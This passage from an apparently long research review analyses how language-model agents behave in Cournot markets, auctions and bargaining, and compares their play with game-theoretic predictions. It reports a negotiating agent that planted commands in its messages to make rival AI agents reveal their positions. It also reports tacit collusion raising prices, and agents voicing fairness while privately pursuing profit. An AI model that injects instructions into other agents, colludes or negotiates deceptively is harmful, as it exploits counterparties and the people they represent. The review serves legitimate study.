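This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The best investment was always the maximum allowed, which is much easier to find than the best output against a rival that keeps changing. The simulation shows that a best-responder would have returned to equilibrium, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could do so.

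The success against the best-responding firm doesn't show how far ahead GPT-4 looked. In the worked example above, a far-sighted firm could exploit a best-responding rival by always producing 45. The rival would settle at 22.5, and the far-sighted firm would earn 1,012.5 instead of 900. In Deshpande and Jacobson's two-firm market, however, the equilibrium output is also the best constant output against this rival, so short-sighted and far-sighted firms should both choose it.

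The size of the price increase also depends on their demand formula, which sets the price at 100 divided by total output, so customers spend 100 in total whatever the price. The two firms can always raise their joint profit by selling less, so no joint optimum limits how high the price can go. If each produced half its equilibrium amount, profit per firm would rise from 20 to 32.5. Either firm could then earn about 36.8 by expanding alone, so each would still have an incentive to deviate.

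### Large and small firms

Deshpande and Jacobson also ran markets with five GPT-4 firms, whose equilibrium shares were 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. Average prices in the three runs were 12 to 32 percent above the equilibrium price. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium amounts, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit.

The smallest firm's behaviour fits best response. If the other four cut their output by a fifth, its most profitable output would rise from 5 to about 13. With the same cut by its rivals, the largest firm should also have expanded slightly, from 35 to about 37, but it produced less. The same model therefore moved toward its best response as the smallest firm and away from it as the largest.

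When Deshpande and Jacobson made the largest firm a best-responder, prices fell towards the equilibrium. When the two largest firms best-responded, prices were almost exactly at the equilibrium. Part of this effect is automatic, because a best-responder produces more when others produce less. But the remaining GPT-4 firms also moved closer to their equilibrium output, which suggests that they restricted production only while their larger rivals did the same.

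### Fairness in the agents' reasoning

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) give fairness a central role in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. They had Gemini Pro, which reasoned before choosing, play a Cournot game and a game where agents bid for shares of a resource.

The prompts strongly affected the results. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round converged to the one-shot equilibrium. Agents told to maximise total profit over several rounds changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Agents given a third kind of prompt were told that lower bids would benefit everyone and were advised to signal cooperation, match a cooperative opponent and punish exploitation.

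In the bidding game, two agents that each value the whole resource at 2 bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. With the third prompt, the agents moved towards such low bids. One agent kept its bid at 0.1 after its opponent bid 0.2, reasoning that the opponent would probably come down to match it. The agent was following the advice in the prompt, so this is weak evidence of a spontaneous preference for cooperation or fairness.

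The Cournot game has the same structure as the worked example, with all outputs divided by six. The outputs in one ten-round game, multiplied by six to match the example, were as follows.

- Both agents started at the equilibrium output of 30.
- In round 2, the first agent cut its output to 24 while the second stayed at 30.
- Over the next two rounds, the first agent went down to 22.5 and the second to 24.
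- In round 5, both produced 22.5, the output with the highest joint profit.

Yao and colleagues model this behaviour by assuming that an agent maximises its own profit, plus a weight θ times the other agent's profit, minus a penalty for unequal outputs. Ignoring the penalty, the first agent's output implies θ = (90 − 2q₁ − q₂) / q₂. When the first agent produced 24 and the second produced 30, θ was (90 − 48 − 30) / 30 = 0.4. When both produced 22.5, θ was 1, as if each agent cared equally about both profits.

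But θ doesn't show why the agents made these choices. A selfish agent that expected its partner to reciprocate would make the same choices and receive the same θ. The agents also dropped their restraint as the end approached. One raised its output to 27 in round 9, and in the final round an agent produced 31.5, the exact best response to 27. An agent that valued the other's profit for its own sake would have no reason to abandon restraint in the last round.

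Yao and colleagues also found that groups of agents behaved erratically when they saw only total output instead of each agent's output. Since total output determines everyone's profit, they take this as a sign that fairness matters to the agents. Punishment would explain the behavior equally well, because an agent that can't see who raised output doesn't know whom to match or punish.

### Punishment, fairness or inertia

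A researcher can tell these explanations apart by forcing one firm to change its output and observing how the other responds. Suppose both firms in the worked example have been producing 22.5, and the researcher makes one of them produce 33.75 for a single period.

| How the other firm chooses | Its output in the next period |
|---|---|
| Inertia: it repeats its own last output | 22.5 |
| Best response to the rival's last output | about 28.1 |
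| Punishment: it returns to the one-shot equilibrium | 30 |
| Equal treatment: it matches the rival's last output | 33.75 |

Yao and colleagues ran almost exactly this test. When they raised the second agent's output to the equivalent of 33.75, the first agent produced 30. This fits punishment best, although the first agent gave up very little, since producing 30 earns 787.5 and the best response would have earned 791. Yao and colleagues read the choice as dislike of inequality, but one output isn't enough to distinguish that motive from a simple return to the equilibrium.

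After the researchers cut the second agent's output to 15, the first agent went back to 22.5 and earned about 1,181. The best response, 37.5, would have earned about 1,406. An agent that looked only one move ahead would not have given up that much profit, and one that simply matched its rival would have produced 15. Returning to 22.5 makes sense if the agent was trying to restore cooperation.

This is still not equilibrium play in the strict sense. The agents knew the game had ten rounds, so backward induction leads to an output of 30 in every round. They behaved more like the models that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma until shortly before the end. Yao and colleagues also do not specify which prompt they used for this run. If the prompt recommended punishment, the agent may have been following instructions.

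Inertia probably explains some of the results from Yao and colleagues' plain multi-round prompt, where agents changed slowly and their starting point mattered. It's a poor explanation for the high prices in Deshpande and Jacobson's markets, because the firms started at the equilibrium and moved away from it. Fairness doesn't explain those prices well either, because the firms couldn't see one another's profits and the gains were often uneven.

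The most likely remaining explanations for GPT-4's behaviour there are that it expected retaliation or that it had difficulty finding the best output. Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that the firms may have relied on a threat or on implicit trust, but they didn't test for a threat by forcing a firm to expand and recording how its rivals responded.

A stronger experiment would repeat the forced expansion many times in a game with no known end and no advice about cooperation in the prompt. In some runs, the researchers could also tell an agent that its rival will never learn how much it produces. An agent that restricts output only because it fears retaliation should then produce more, while one that values fairness should keep restricting it.

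## Auctions: what bids reveal about reasoning

For the simplest auctions, theory gives an exact equilibrium bid for every bidder, so researchers can easily measure how far a language model's bid is from equilibrium. Inferring what the model predicted its rivals would do is much harder, because the same bid is often optimal for a wide range of predictions.

### Second-price and clock auctions

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to Ann.

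- Bidding $25 instead of $30 matters only if the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30. Ann then loses an auction she could have won at a profit.
- Bidding $35 matters only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35. Ann then wins and pays more than the item is worth to her.

Ann's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so no bid does better than her value, $30. This makes bidding one's value a dominant strategy. An equilibrium player, a best-responder with any belief, and a model that has memorized the textbook rule all bid $30, so we can't infer a bidder's beliefs from a truthful bid.

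In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps, and at each step every bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the second-to-last one dropped out. Ann should stay until the price reaches $30, which leads to the same result as the second-price auction, but the clock makes the right choice easier to see. At a price of $20, leaving earns nothing and staying with a plan to leave at $30 cannot lose money, so Ann doesn't need to consider what her rivals might bid.

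### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Ann has to bid below her value to make a profit, and her best bid may depend on her rivals.

Suppose there are n bidders, whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to V, and each rival bids a fixed share a of their value. Rival bids are then spread evenly from 0 to aV. A bid of b beats one rival with probability b/(aV), and all of them with probability (b/(aV))^(n−1). If Ann's value is v, her expected profit is

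(v − b) × (b/(aV))^(n−1).

Expected profit is highest when (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which gives b = v × (n − 1)/n. If everyone bids this share of their value, nobody gains by changing their bid, so this is the equilibrium. Ann should bid $15 against one rival and $20 against two. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the equilibrium bid equals the strongest rival's average value, assuming that value is below the bidder's own.

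Ann's best response doesn't depend on the rivals' share a, as long as a is at least (n − 1)/n, so she bids the same whether her rivals bid the equilibrium share or their full value. Rivals who bid at random between 0 and V produce the same spread of bids as rivals who bid their full value, so a level-1 player who expects random bids also bids the equilibrium amount, as do players at every higher level. The standard first-price experiment therefore can't distinguish a best-responder from an equilibrium player.

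The best response and the equilibrium bid differ only when rivals bid low. If two rivals have values up to $49 and each bids half their value, neither bids more than $24.50. A bidder with a value of $45 should then bid $24.50 rather than the equilibrium bid of $30.

A simpler test would give a model a value of $30 and state that its only rival will bid exactly $10. The table assumes that bids go up in 10-cent steps.

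| How the model chooses | Bid | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the rival | $10.10 | $19.90 |
| Two-bidder equilibrium | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Habit of bidding just below value | $29.00 | $1.00 |

In a second run, the rival could bid $20. A best-responder would raise its bid to $20.10, while an equilibrium player would still bid $15 and lose.

### How five models bid

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in seven kinds of auction. The September 2026 version covers three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), one reasoning model (GPT-5-mini) and one small model (Llama 3 8B). All are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. Three copies of the same model competed in each auction, and each copy wrote a short plan before bidding.

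Shah and colleagues measured deviation as the average distance between actual and predicted bids, expressed as a percentage of the average predicted bid. If the predicted bids average $16 and the actual bids differ from them by $4 on average, the deviation is 25 percent. They reconstructed the human figures from published summaries, so those figures are approximate.

| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
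|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 54.9 |
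| Clock, exits visible | 3.5 | – | – | 5.7 | 0.8 | – |

A dash means there were few or no usable bids. GPT-5-mini, for example, gave the dominant strategy in the clock auctions but never completed the step-by-step procedure.

With independent values, all 87 of GPT-5-mini's first-price bids were within 2 percent of the equilibrium bid. But a model that best-responds to truthful rivals would make the same bids, and so would one that had memorized the equilibrium formula.

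The other models made larger errors in second-price auctions, usually in the opposite direction from people. With independent values, about 92 percent of people's untruthful bids were above the bidder's value. Among the models' bids that missed the value by more than 2 percent, 81 percent of GPT-4o's, 94 percent of Llama's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude mostly bid too high, and with related values it mostly bid too low like the others.

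Even so, the three large models without extended reasoning did worse in much the same auctions as people did. In 8 of 10 pairs of private-value formats, GPT-4o deviated more in the same format as people did. The same was true of Claude and Gemini in 5 of 6 pairs.

### The same discount under every payment rule

A simple habit may explain part of this similarity. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared bids under three payment rules. The third-price auction is the most revealing because the winner pays only the third-highest bid and the equilibrium is to bid well above one's value. The table shows the average bid as a percentage of value, with the equilibrium for three bidders.

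| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 67 | 100 | 200 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 88 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88 | 93 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98 | 107 | 107 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 82 | 75 |

The payment rule hardly affected the bids. Under each rule, GPT-4o wrote in 60 to 68 percent of its plans that it intended to bid below its value for the item. That reasoning suits an auction where the winner pays their own bid, but GPT-4o also used it where the winner pays less than they bid.

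A bidder who always offers 88 percent of value deviates from the equilibrium bid by 12 percent in a second-price auction and by 32 percent in a three-bidder first-price auction. First-price auctions would therefore look harder for this bidder, as they do for people, even though it uses the same rule in both.

Risk aversion could explain why the models bid too much in first-price auctions, although the prompt told them to maximise expected profit. It can't explain the low second-price bids, because bidding one's value is the dominant strategy there regardless of risk attitude. Random noise is a poor explanation too, since it should produce errors in both directions.

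The second-price errors cost little. Against two truthful rivals with values up to $49, a bidder with a value of $30 expects to earn about $3.75. Bidding 88 percent of value lowers this by 15 cents.

The first-price errors cost more, and GPT-4o didn't correct them with experience. Shah and colleagues had it play 15 rounds, showed it all the earlier bids and told it to learn from them. Its average deviation was 25.2 percent in both the first five and the last five rounds. A bid 25 percent above the equilibrium is five-sixths of value. If all three bidders bid this much, a bidder with a value of $30 bids $25 and earns about $1.87 on average. Bidding $20 instead would earn $2.40. GPT-4o had the information to find a better reply to its rivals but didn't use it.

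### Changing the presentation

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a clearer presentation of the auction helps GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. All four bid closer to their true values in a clock auction. Gemma's average bid rose from $5.30 below its value to $0.30 below, and GPT-4o's rose from $3.30 below to $0.50 below.

They then kept the sealed second-price auction and added different pieces of text to the prompt. The table shows the average distance between bid and value.

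| Added text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| States that all bidders are rational and know this of one another | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
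| Asks what the others expect the model to do | $3.16 | $3.87 |

The changes in the fourth and last rows could easily be due to chance. The first two improvements are statistically significant on their own, but narrowly miss significance after correcting for the twenty texts tested.

The question about the other bidders should have made no difference, because truthful bidding is the best response whatever the others bid, but it made all four models bid less accurately. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may be trying to best-respond to the competition they expect instead of playing the dominant strategy. In one plan, GPT-4o had a value of $33, assumed that the others would bid $25 to $30, and bid $31. That bid would suit a first-price auction. These models may be responding to predicted opponents without calculating the best response correctly.

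The second text improved the models' bids but not their explanations. None of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what the bidder pays. Asking for the worst case changed what the models wrote but not how well they bid.

Shah and colleagues changed only the description of the sealed auction, telling models to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out of an ascending clock auction. This cut GPT-4o's deviation from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. The payoffs were identical, so neither best response nor equilibrium play predicts these changes.

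Stronger models are less sensitive to wording, but it can still change their bids. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids were within 3 cents of their value on average under the standard description. Another version called the highest rival bid the "price to win" and explained that a bidder who beats it pays that price. This is still a second-price auction, and the two GPT-5 models kept bidding their value. Claude Sonnet 5's bids differed from its value by $8.70 on average, about as much as if it had always bid two-thirds of its value. In most of its plans for this version, it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium for that game.

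### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of that value. The winner usually has the highest estimate, and bidders who don't allow for this tend to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. To avoid it, a bidder has to consider what winning would imply about the rivals' estimates.

When GPT-4o bid against copies of itself in first-price auctions, winners lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. In second-price auctions, they gained $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven. People's losses also grow with the number of bidders. Even GPT-5-mini, which bid almost perfectly when values were independent, deviated by 30 percent in these first-price auctions.

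The design makes it hard to say which step the models got wrong. In Shah and colleagues' main setup, the true value was between $20 and $29, and each estimate could be off by up to $20. An estimate of $35 is equally compatible with every value in that range. A bidder who knew the range should have ignored this estimate, so some errors may come from trusting a nearly useless estimate rather than from failing to think about rivals.

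### Last-minute bids

Shah and colleagues also simulated an eBay-style auction. Each bidder gives the platform a maximum bid, and the platform raises the current price only enough to keep the highest bidder in the lead. Three copies of GPT-4o could raise their maximum bids over ten periods.

In auctions with a fixed end, the winner made the decisive bid in the last period 63 percent of the time. The share fell to 7 percent in a second version, which added another period whenever a last-minute bid changed the leader. Real bidders also waited until the last minute more often on eBay, which had a fixed end, than on Amazon's early auction site, which extended its auctions.

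Bidding late makes sense against rivals who raise their bids when outbid, because it leaves them no time to respond. It gains nothing against rivals who entered their full value at the start. GPT-4o's late bidding is therefore consistent with best-responding to rivals that react. But late bidding is also a well-known eBay strategy, and the model may have been following common advice. Researchers could test this by telling the model that its rivals have already fixed their maximum bids, since a best-responder would then have no reason to wait.

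### Changing the rivals

No published experiment seems to change only what a model knows about its rivals in a first-price auction with independent values. Zhang and Sarkar varied the opponent's description in their all-pay auction, but to test reasoning depth. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) pits models against programs with fixed patterns, but reports the results for a number-guessing game. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave bidding agents two versions of a prompt, one with a statement that lower bids mean lower payments and the other with a statement that higher bids are more likely to win. Neither version included information about the rival.

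Two studies come closer by varying the models' opponents. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulates households that trade electricity, with both buyers and sellers submitting bids. When language models controlled every household, sellers gradually pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium by exploiting the buyers' poor alternatives. This could be a best response to buyers who will accept high prices, or tacit collusion among sellers.

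*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* placed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions with simulated bidders, including some that played the equilibrium. Both models deviated from equilibrium and suffered from the winner's curse when their estimates were high, although feedback from earlier auctions reduced this. The study also found that equilibrium bidding may not be the best response to such models, especially when they bid aggressively. When values are independent and evenly spread, by contrast, the best response stays the same even if rivals bid too large a share of their value. Common-value auctions may therefore be a better test of whether a model adjusts to its opponents.

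## Negotiation: equilibrium splits or predicted concessions?

Auction rules turn bids into a price, but negotiators have to agree on one, so a good offer depends on what the other side will accept. This makes negotiation a natural place to look for best responses to a predicted opponent, but a fair-minded agent often makes the same offer as one that predicts what its opponent will accept.

### What theory predicts

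In the ultimatum game, a purely self-interested responder accepts any positive offer rather than get nothing. A self-interested proposer who knows this offers 1 point out of 100. A proposer who doubts that the responder will accept any positive offer has to weigh the size of each offer against its chance of acceptance. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance (%) | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average payoff |
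|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 18 |
| 30 | 60 | 70 | 42 |
| 40 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The best response is to offer 40. But a model may also offer 40 because it has read that people usually do, or 50 because it favours equal shares. An experimenter could separate these motives by telling the proposer that the responder is a program that accepts any offer of at least 10. A best-responder would then offer 10, and a model that favours equal shares would still offer 50.

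In alternating-offer bargaining, a player who rejects an offer makes the next one. The discount factor d measures patience. With d = 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. *Information Bargaining* (2025) presents Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 solution for a game with no final round. Let x be the share the proposer keeps. A responder who rejects becomes the proposer and keeps x one round later, which is worth d × x today. The proposer offers exactly that much, so 1 − x = d × x, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). The players agree immediately.

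When both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6 percent, which is too close to half to distinguish equilibrium play from an even split. The two predictions differ much more when one player is less patient than the other. If the proposer's discount factor is d₁ and the responder's is d₂, the proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) in equilibrium.

| Proposer's discount factor | Responder's discount factor | Proposer's equilibrium share (%) |
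|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 93.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15.6 |

A best-responder should make these offers only if it expects the opponent to accept its equilibrium share but refuse anything less. For example, a patient proposer who expects an impatient responder to refuse anything under 30 percent may do best to offer 30 percent rather than 6 percent.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

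Models usually offer far more than the equilibrium amount. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent, close to the 40 percent average in human experiments, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles drawn from a survey of human values offered 41 percent on average. Responders in that simulation were much more likely to reject low offers, so a generous offer could have been a good response. But the researchers wanted the agents to behave like people, and imitation explains the offers equally well.

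Another possibility is that the models are agreeable by habit. Affonso also ran a Nash demand game, in which Anthropic's models asked for only 32 to 41 percent of the prize. Two players who each ask for 41 percent leave 18 percent unclaimed. Affonso argues that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits, because demands fell between 32 and 51 percent whatever a model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma. However, Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative in the study, made demands at the low end of that range.

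In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told each proposer and responder to be greedy, fair or selfless, then had them divide $10 over up to five rounds. The six models included GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o3-mini and a small version of DeepSeek R1. Pairs of fair agents always reached a deal, nearly always in the first round. Greedy and selfless agents almost always described strategies that fitted their assigned disposition, but the splits were less extreme than the researchers expected.

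Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences moderates the extremes. But a greedy agent that expects a refusal also has good reason to ask for less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it varied how the agents were told to behave but not what they knew about their counterparts. Prompts to think about the other player's beliefs and desires seemed to bring play closer to human norms, but most of that effect disappeared in an analysis that accounted for similarities between repeated games.

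Responders' choices may come from familiar descriptions of the game, as Bin Tareaf's modified version suggested. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models, like people, rejected more unfair offers when the prompt put them in a sad or disgusted mood, and suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from published research.

### Alternating offers with known patience

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the closest test of Rubinstein's prediction. A seller with a cost of 30 per unit bargains with a buyer who can resell each unit for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40). The prompt gives both players' discount factors but not the equilibrium strategy. The nine models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and seven were reasoning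 models.

Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium that accounts for the buyer's private information. The table shows the buyer's average share of the joint profit.

| Discount factors | Equilibrium (%) | Model against its own copy (%) | Different flagship models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13 | 40.2 | 46.1 |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91 | 70.9 | 80.6 |

When copies of the same model bargained with each other, patience shifted the split in the predicted direction, but by only 31 points, compared with 78 in equilibrium. Neither equilibrium play nor a fixed preference for equal shares, which would produce no shift, can explain this result. Best response could explain it if the patient side expected the other to refuse a very unequal deal. A compromise between the equilibrium calculation and a norm of fairness could also explain it.

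The shift doesn't even prove that the agents considered each other's patience. Lowering the seller's discount factor also changes the seller's own prompt, and an agent told that delay reduces its payoff may simply give in sooner. Researchers could test this by having a model bargain with a program whose behaviour stays fixed, and changing only what the model is told about the program's patience. An equilibrium player should then change its offers, while a best-responder that also knows exactly how the program will act should not.

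Liang and Xu attribute 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the factors in their analysis explained only about 15 percent of the total variation. The choice of model also made a large difference, and the analysis included it only as a broad capability tier. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 38 percent for GPT-5.2, 54 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 91 percent for Qwen3-Max. The equilibrium was the same for all three, so at least some of them were far from it.

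Qwen3-Max seems to concede habitually when selling. Against the other two flagship models, it kept only 27 percent as a seller but about 60 percent as a buyer, whereas general agreeableness would have lowered its share in both roles.

The agents also took longer to agree than they would in equilibrium, averaging 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25, and the flagship models took longest. A player who could predict which offer the other would accept in round 3 would usually do better to make an equivalent offer in round 1, but one who is unsure may have good reason to wait, because each rejection reveals something about the opponent. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 settle sooner but did not significantly change how it divided the profit, so there is no sign here that extra reasoning brings the split closer to equilibrium.

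Some deals were mistakes regardless of what the agent believed about its opponent. At least one side took a loss in 36 percent of GPT-4o mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen 2.5 14B's, although both sides had instructions in their prompt to reject such deals. Neither is a reasoning model. The flagship models made no such deals when negotiating with copies of themselves. Liang and Xu classify most of the errors as overestimates of revenue, but an excessive willingness to agree would produce the same contracts.

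*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing the other side's patience matters. In the benchmark, 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 played about 80,000 games of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion. Players in the bargaining games had discount factors from 0.8 to 1, and either knew each other's discount factors or didn't. The fairness score is 100 for an even split, 96 for 60–40 and 84 for 70–30.

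Hiding the other player's discount factor raised the fairness score by 2.8 to 3.8 points, depending on the version of the game. The models seem to have used the discount factor when they could see it, as both best response and equilibrium play require. More failed negotiations, which count as perfectly fair, can't easily explain the increase, because efficiency also rose slightly. The score doesn't show which player got the larger share, so we can't tell whether the extra inequality when the discount factor was visible favoured the more patient player.

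### Bargaining in ordinary language

Most real negotiations include arguments as well as numbers. According to Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, work on NegotiationArena, an early test platform from 2024, found that outcomes depend strongly on surface tactics in the messages.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied such tactics at a much larger scale. They invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then ran about 120,000 negotiations in which every agent met every other. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer.

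Agents with warmer instructions closed more deals but claimed less value in each. They still earned more overall in the rental and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions across several issues. Agents with more dominant instructions claimed more when they reached a deal. The best all-round agent prepared with step-by-step reasoning, closed 81 percent of its negotiations, and claimed more value than 93 percent of its competitors.

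This is the same trade-off as in the ultimatum table, where a more generous offer earns less but is more likely to succeed. The result doesn't show that the agents understood the trade-off, because the warm agents were following their instructions and the published analysis averages over opponents instead of checking whether an agent asked for more from a soft counterpart than from a tough one. The agent that claimed the most value inserted commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their positions. This was a clever way to respond to a language model, but the person who wrote the prompt devised it.

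People also chose their own instructions, so warm and dominant prompts may have differed in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes adjusting warmth and dominance in small steps, so researchers could vary one while holding everything else constant.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

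Random assignment makes this good evidence that the stronger model bargains better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that users with weaker agents lose money to stronger agents, and Shadarevian and colleagues found that their card-game ranking also predicts results in a negotiation game. But these results don't show how the stronger models get better deals. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. They may have recognized Haiku as a weaker opponent and asked for more, or made the same demands of both and met less resistance from Haiku.

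One sale from *Project Deal* looks more like agents following a norm. A buyer's agent announced it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. A seller's agent asked for $75 for a folding bike, the buyer offered $55, and they settled on $65 after the seller suggested splitting the difference. A seller trying to exploit what the buyer had revealed would probably have held out longer. The owner may have been happy with $65, though, and in another market Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

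In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers could agree on any price from $225,000 to $235,000, but many deals ended at one edge of that range rather than splitting the difference. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, also opened with extreme offers even when the prompt described their side as weak. They seem to follow a standard bargaining script that takes little account of the opponent.

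*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini buyers generally paid more when the seller started higher, and less when the buyer made the first offer. The effect of a high opening may simply be habit, but a buyer who doesn't know the seller's lowest price could also reasonably treat a high opening as evidence that the lowest price is high.

### Why beliefs are hard to score

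Private information makes the equilibrium much harder to calculate. In Liang and Xu's game, a buyer with high demand wants to seem like one with low demand, because the seller would then expect less money. An equilibrium has to specify what each type of buyer does and what the seller concludes from every possible offer, including offers that nobody makes in equilibrium. Many such games have several equilibria, so a researcher may not know which one to compare a model with.

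Liang and Xu's agents accounted for part of this problem. Their written reasoning showed an intention to imitate a low-demand buyer in an average of 13.8 percent of cases when demand was high and 1.3 percent when it was low. But high-demand buyers did not imitate more often when their patience gave them more reason to. Sellers who opened usually proposed about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels. In equilibrium, they would make an offer designed to reveal whether the buyer's demand was high or low.

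Even a program built to infer an opponent's type can misjudge it. Arnold's agent used equilibrium formulas to choose its offers and a language model only to write the messages. In one game, the agent raised its estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92 after a single demand. That change lowers the equilibrium share of a proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 from 69 to 47 percent. The opponents that caused this problem were often erratic, so their demands were weak evidence of their patience. Arnold found that several theoretically optimal policies lost substantial amounts against real opponents. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams.

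Negotiating in free-form language allows moves that nobody can list in advance, such as threats, excuses and promises. Shapira and colleagues point out that a proposal to split a company 40–60 can sound like a compliment or a complaint, depending on the reason given. A negotiator's statements are also poor evidence of its beliefs, because "I can't go below $60" may be a bluff. Liang and Xu found that some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while privately reasoning about their own profit, so fair-sounding language is weak evidence of a fairness motive, as it was in the market games.

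The models that companies deploy may be particularly weak at predicting people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well models predicted people's real decisions in games before and after the training that makes them helpful and acceptable to users. The versions without this training predicted better in 75 of 79 comparisons in bargaining and 25 of 26 in price negotiation. The trained versions did better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer ones, when the players had no history together. A model that predicts people will follow the norm may misjudge how they react to an earlier insult or concession, and then choose a poor offer even if that offer is the best response to its prediction.

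Researchers can test for best response without solving for the equilibrium. As in simpler games, they can ask the model for its predictions in a separate run. In a negotiation, they would ask how likely the counterpart is to accept each of several prices and what will happen if it refuses. If a model predicts that a seller will almost certainly accept $50 but still offers $65, a wrong prediction can't be the reason for the higher offer.

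## What each pattern means for predictability and safety

What a company or regulator needs to know to predict how an agent will deal with strangers depends on how the agent chooses. If it plays the equilibrium, the payoffs are enough. If it best-responds, they also need to know what it expects its counterpart to do. If its choice depends on the prompt's wording, they need the exact prompt, and may have no better way to predict the choice than to run the agent.

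### Forecasts from payoffs, beliefs and wording

An equilibrium player is easy to predict when the game has one equilibrium, but the predicted outcome may be bad. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two equilibrium players will both defect. An overseer can at least calculate a remedy, since a fine of more than 2 points for defecting makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

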